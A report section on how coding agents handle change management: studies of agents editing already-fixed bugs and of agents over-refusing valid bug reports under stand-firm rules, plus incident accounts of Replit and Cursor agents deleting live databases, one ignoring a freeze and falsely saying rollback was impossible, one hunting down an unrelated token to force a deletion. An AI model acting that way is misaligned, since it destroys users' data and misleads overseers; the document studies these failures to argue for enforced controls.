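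The grader would also need to know what the project expects. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that the intent behind a pull request may depend on offline discussions, the project's conventions or the maintainers' expectations, and that the task description extracted for training can omit all of these. It addresses this by filtering out low-quality tasks, which makes the reward more reliable but may also remove some of the tasks in which unwritten norms mattered most. Another approach would be to restore the missing context and train on pairs of similar requests, where one needs a one-line repair and the other a change across several files.

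## Holding off, asking first and keeping a way back

The bug-repair training in the previous section always gave the model something to repair. In maintenance work, an agent may receive a report about a bug that a colleague fixed last week, or find a real fault when nobody is allowed to change the live system. It should then leave the code alone or ask somebody. These decisions are part of change management, much of which doesn't appear in the diff.

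Suppose a customer of the online shop reports that the refund on a discounted order came out one cent short. A careful engineer would take five steps:

1. Confirm that the change is needed, by repeating the refund on the current version and looking for a recent commit that deals with it.
2. Check for a freeze. The shop allows only emergency releases in the two weeks before Christmas.
3. Get approval from somebody who answers for payments.
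4. Release in stages, sending 1% of refunds through the new code, then 10%, then all of them, and stopping if errors rise.
5. Keep a tested rollback, which means practising the return to the old version, data included, before the release.

| Step | Traces in the repository and its pull requests | Records in other systems | What only people may know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the need | An earlier fix, a test for the bug | Support tickets, error logs | Whether the customer's case was typical |
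| Respect a freeze | At most a gap between commits | Calendar, chat, release tool | What counts as an emergency |
| Get approval | Recorded approvals, a list of code owners | Access settings | Who really understands the payment code |
| Release in stages | Switches that turn a feature on for some users | Release percentages, error graphs | Which small rise in errors is worrying |
| Keep a tested rollback | Old versions, scripts that reverse a database change | Backups | Whether anybody has ever restored one |

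An agent that learned only from the repository would know least about freezes. A two-week gap between commits could be a freeze or a holiday, and the history doesn't show which releases the team postponed.

An agent could also misunderstand rollback. Git can restore old versions of the code, but not the customer data that a faulty version deleted. According to Replit's documentation for its hosted databases, restoring an earlier state affects the whole database and can replace newer data. If an online shop's agent deletes one table at noon and the team restores the 11:59 copy of the database at three, the shop loses three hours of orders unless somebody saves them first.

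### Asked to fix what was already fixed

Researchers at ETH Zurich tested whether agents hold off by asking them to fix bugs that the latest commit had already fixed. The first version of the test, published on the ETH SRI lab's blog, used 235 tasks, 100 from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from less popular projects. The agents could add tests or documentation, but any other change to the code counted as a failure. None of the nine models left the code alone in much more than half of the tasks, and most left it alone in under 30%.

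GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 24% of the tasks. Telling it to reproduce the bug before patching raised this only to 30%. Also telling it to make no change if the bug was gone raised it to 77%.

The lab then tried the same wording in cases where an earlier agent's fix was wrong and the code still needed work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no change in 70% of these cases, and GPT-5.4 mini in 94%. The wording seems to have made overeager agents passive, but the blog gives no figure for the same cases without the wording.

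Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) make that comparison more fully in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, using 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how often each agent left the code unchanged, which was right only when the earlier fix was correct. The figures aren't comparable with the blog's, because the tasks differ.

| Instruction added to the bug report | Correct fix: Sonnet 4.6 | Correct fix: GPT-5.4 mini | Wrong fix: Sonnet 4.6 | Wrong fix: GPT-5.4 mini |
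|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code | 56.5% | 36.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

The added wording increased passivity by 11 and 16 percentage points, but most of the passivity was already there. Without the wording, the agents left wrong fixes alone at least as often as correct ones. This suggests that they could hardly tell a good fix from a bad one, although the two groups of tasks differ.

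The wrong fix also reduced the share of tasks solved by more than the wording did. With no earlier attempt in the code, the two agents solved 27.3% and 24.4% of the same tasks. With a wrong fix in place, they solved 8.7% and 5.3%. Adding the wording lowered this to 6.0% and 2.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The wording is therefore probably worth having for a team with many outdated bug reports. Its main danger is that somebody closes a report because an agent says a broken function has been fixed.

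### A rule without its reason

Suppose someone has already tried to fix the shop's one-cent error. The fix works for percentage discounts but not for vouchers, and the customer who complained had a percentage discount. An agent that takes the wording literally reruns the customer's refund calculation, gets the right amount, and reports that the bug is gone.

Engineers leave a repaired function alone because it already works, so another change can only add risk. But one correct refund doesn't show that a refund function works. An agent that knows only the rule can follow it exactly and still be wrong, while an engineer who knows the reason for it would test a voucher too.

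The experiment doesn't prove this reading of the result, because Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test an instruction that included its reason. Perhaps the agents would have made the same mistake even if they had known the reason, because they are poor at thinking of the other cases. A team can guard against both possibilities by spelling out more of the check. For example, the bug-fixing process in *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) has the agent run nearby tests as well as the one for the bug, and say what its fix does not address.

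In the tasks with a correct fix, many of the needless edits came in runs where the agent had recognized that the bug was already fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues used a language model to classify Sonnet's actions in each run. When the instruction said only to reproduce and fix the bug, Sonnet acknowledged in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already fixed, but left the code alone in only 65.5%. Adding the option of reporting that the bug was gone barely changed the first figure, to 81.0%, but raised the second to 80.5%. More reasoning was no substitute for that option, as raising GPT-5.4 mini's effort from low to extra high increased its score by about four points, which is within the range of chance.

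Gloaguen and colleagues blame training in which nearly every task requires a patch. They didn't train a model to test this.

Agents make a similar error when users complain about code. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard agents needlessly edited their code after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. Under rules to stand firm, one model made the opposite error and left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports about unfinished work. Before replying, agents using a third method recorded which claims about the code they had tested. They made needless edits after 23% to 50% of mistaken complaints, and the model that had been given the rules to stand firm now attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports. Eleven reports is a small sample, but the method has an advantage over a blanket rule because the agent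 stands firm only where it has a test result to rely on.

### When a request gives permission

An agent also has to judge whether anybody has asked for a change. If a developer asks "Why is the refund page slow?", the agent should find the cause and wait, because the developer may decide the page is fast enough. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses this standard: "A critique is not a work order." It judges each action by whether the agent had permission at that moment. "Implement the following plan" permits the edits in the plan, and a question halfway through doesn't withdraw or widen that permission. Edits, deletions, installations and commits need permission, but reading files and searching don't.

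Under this standard, an agent commits a violation if it does the work and then asks whether to continue. The same habit caused much more trouble in two cases where the agent could reach live data than it would in a ten-line edit that anybody can undo, where the standard may seem fussy.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business software community SaaStr, spent several days building an app with Replit's coding agent. On 18 July 2025, he posted that the agent had deleted his live database during a freeze. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent said it had panicked when database queries came back empty. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of the real cause, and much of the rest of the story comes from Lemkin's own posts.

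The norm was written down only in the conversation, where Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent about the freeze. According to SaaStr's account, he warned it about the freeze eleven times in capitals. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes him on the eleven warnings just after describing a database of 4,000 invented people, so the warnings may have been about made-up data instead.

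The agent's instructions apparently included the norm, since in screenshots reported by SFist (2025) it admitted to disregarding a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It had no such clear sign of where the live data began, because the test version and the live app shared one database. SaaStr's team hadn't realised the database was shared.

Lemkin could ask the agent to stop changing things, but he had no setting to enforce the freeze. He reported that when he tried another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds.

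The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback, including for database changes. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked the proper internal documents. The agent's false answer was a failure of teaching, and limiting its permissions would not have corrected it.

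Replit responded by giving each app separate development and live databases, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent only plans. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. With that restriction, the deletion would have failed however the agent interpreted the freeze. SaaStr notes that the planning mode still doesn't enforce a freeze, because the user has to choose it.

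### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when some login details didn't match. It decided to solve this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token (a string that works like a password for programs) and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing domain names. The agent used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, which deleted the live volume in what Crane says was nine seconds.

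This time the norm was only partly written. Cursor's instructions banned "destructive/irreversible git commands", such as forced pushes and hard resets, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a Git command, so the rule didn't literally cover it, though the reason for the rule clearly did. Afterward, the agent wrote that the deletion was far worse than a forced push and that it should have asked first. The project also had a blunter rule against guessing, which the agent admitted breaking when it assumed the deletion would affect only staging.

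The agent quoted both rules afterwards, so it evidently had access to them. It was less likely to know what the token allowed, because Crane didn't know either. But it could have learned from Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and it admitted that it hadn't read how volumes work across environments.

Again, nothing enforced the norm. Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but a deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for any copy from before the evening of 13 April, and an employee explains this difference.

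In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's response to Crane's claim that every Railway token allows everything. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. A token limited to staging would probably have stopped the command, because the volume was in production. It might still have let the agent delete staging data, a permission that managing domains doesn't require.

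PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment records and emails. By Monday, Crane had confirmed that the missing data had been recovered (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*). Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs as well.

### The case for enforcement

In both incidents, the agent had instructions that should have stopped it. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits belong in the systems the agent calls. Newer models may still need those limits. Opus 4.6 is no longer the strongest model, but in July 2026, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that the newer Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only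 part of the data.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows why a well-taught agent may not be enough. Suppose an agent performs 2,000 tasks a year with access to live data and is equally likely to attempt a disastrous command in each. Suppose also that a separate control, such as a permission, stops 99 in 100 attempts.

| Chance of an attempt per task | At least one disaster a year, without the control | With the control |
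|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 2% |

Teaching that prevents nine in ten attempts still leaves an 86% chance of a disaster within the year. The control alone leaves an 18% chance, and the two together leave 2%. The calculation assumes the control is equally effective against every attempt, but a control is less useful against an agent like the one at PocketOS, which searched for a token that would let its command through.

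Permissions are the firmest control, because an agent without permission cannot make the change. Required approval lets the agent make the change, but only with a person's consent each time. For code, teams often use a protected branch, a setting that blocks changes to the main version unless they come through a pull request with the necessary approvals and passing tests. A protected branch would not have helped in either incident, because both agents sent commands straight to the data. A team therefore has to protect each route to the live system separately.

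### Where enforcement falls short

Controls also fail when someone misconfigures them. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division had an outage involving its coding agent Kiro. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which draws on the Financial Times, says that the outage lasted 13 hours, that the agent had an operator's permissions and that no second person had to approve its changes. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It describes a brief interruption to one service in one region and blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, evidently to avoid depending on every role being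 configured correctly.

A control can also block one way of doing something but not another. *Agentic Agile-V* cites a stress test of Claude Code's automatic mode in which permission checks could fail because an agent can sometimes edit a file to get the same effect as running a command.

Replit's separation of databases has a gap of this kind by design. The agent can't touch live data, but when the user publishes the app, structural changes to the development database carry over to the live one. If the agent has dropped a column that seemed unused, publishing drops the live column too. Replit therefore offers a preview before publishing and lists removed or renamed columns among the changes that need care, but somebody still has to recognise that the column matters.

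Restrictions also cause problems, and people try to get around them. In *Go back to unified Database*, a post on Replit's forum, ericgurr asked how to return to a single shared database because the agent could no longer correct errors in the live data. The agent suggested removing the development database, which the user sensibly thought dangerous. The user then planned to work in the database console by hand. The restriction stayed in place, but it moved the risky work to a person who might also make mistakes.

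A permission system can't tell whether a bug still exists or whether a developer's question was a request, so it can't enforce norms that depend on such judgments. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that only one incident involved AI tools, and that the cause was an engineer who followed advice an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. On that account, tighter limits on the agent's access would have made no difference, because an engineer made the change. The agent needed better information, or the habit of checking how old its information was.

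Asking for approval also requires judgement from the agent. An agent that asks "May I clean up the storage volume?" could get a yes as easily as Debian's maintainer did when he asked OpenSSL's developers about the two lines. A more useful request would be "I want to delete volume 3d2c. I haven't confirmed that it belongs to staging, and deletion may also remove its backups." To write that, the agent has to know what it hasn't checked. It also has to judge which steps are harmless, because if it asks before every one of them, the person approving will soon stop reading the requests.

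### Dividing the work

A team can decide case by case whether to teach a norm or enforce it, based on whether a program can detect the breach and whether anybody can undo the damage. The team has to rely almost entirely on teaching to get an agent to confirm that a bug exists, but a mistake does little harm as long as somebody reviews the patch. Deleting a live database is easy to detect and may be permanent, so the agent shouldn't have permission to do it, even if it has never misbehaved.

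Where an action is sometimes right, it is necessary both to teach the agent and to build safeguards into the system. For example, a shop will one day need to drop an old column from its live customer table. The agent has to learn to leave the column in place until no program uses it. The system should let the agent prepare the change and test it on a copy, but require a person's approval for the live step and keep the deleted data for some days. Railway now takes a similar approach, combining delayed deletion with written guides that teach agents what an environment is and what to check before releasing.

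A team can't rely on a backup until someone has tested restoring it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season, after which the show couldn't air. A team can check that its backups work before it needs them by restoring the previous night's copy to a test system every month, using an account that the agent can't reach.

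Freezes need the same combination. The release tool can block all releases between two dates unless a named person overrides it, a setting Lemkin lacked. If the dates are also in a file the agent reads, the agent can finish the refund fix, leave it in a pull request, and report that the release has to wait until after Christmas. Without the file, the agent would see only an unexplained error and might look for a way around it.
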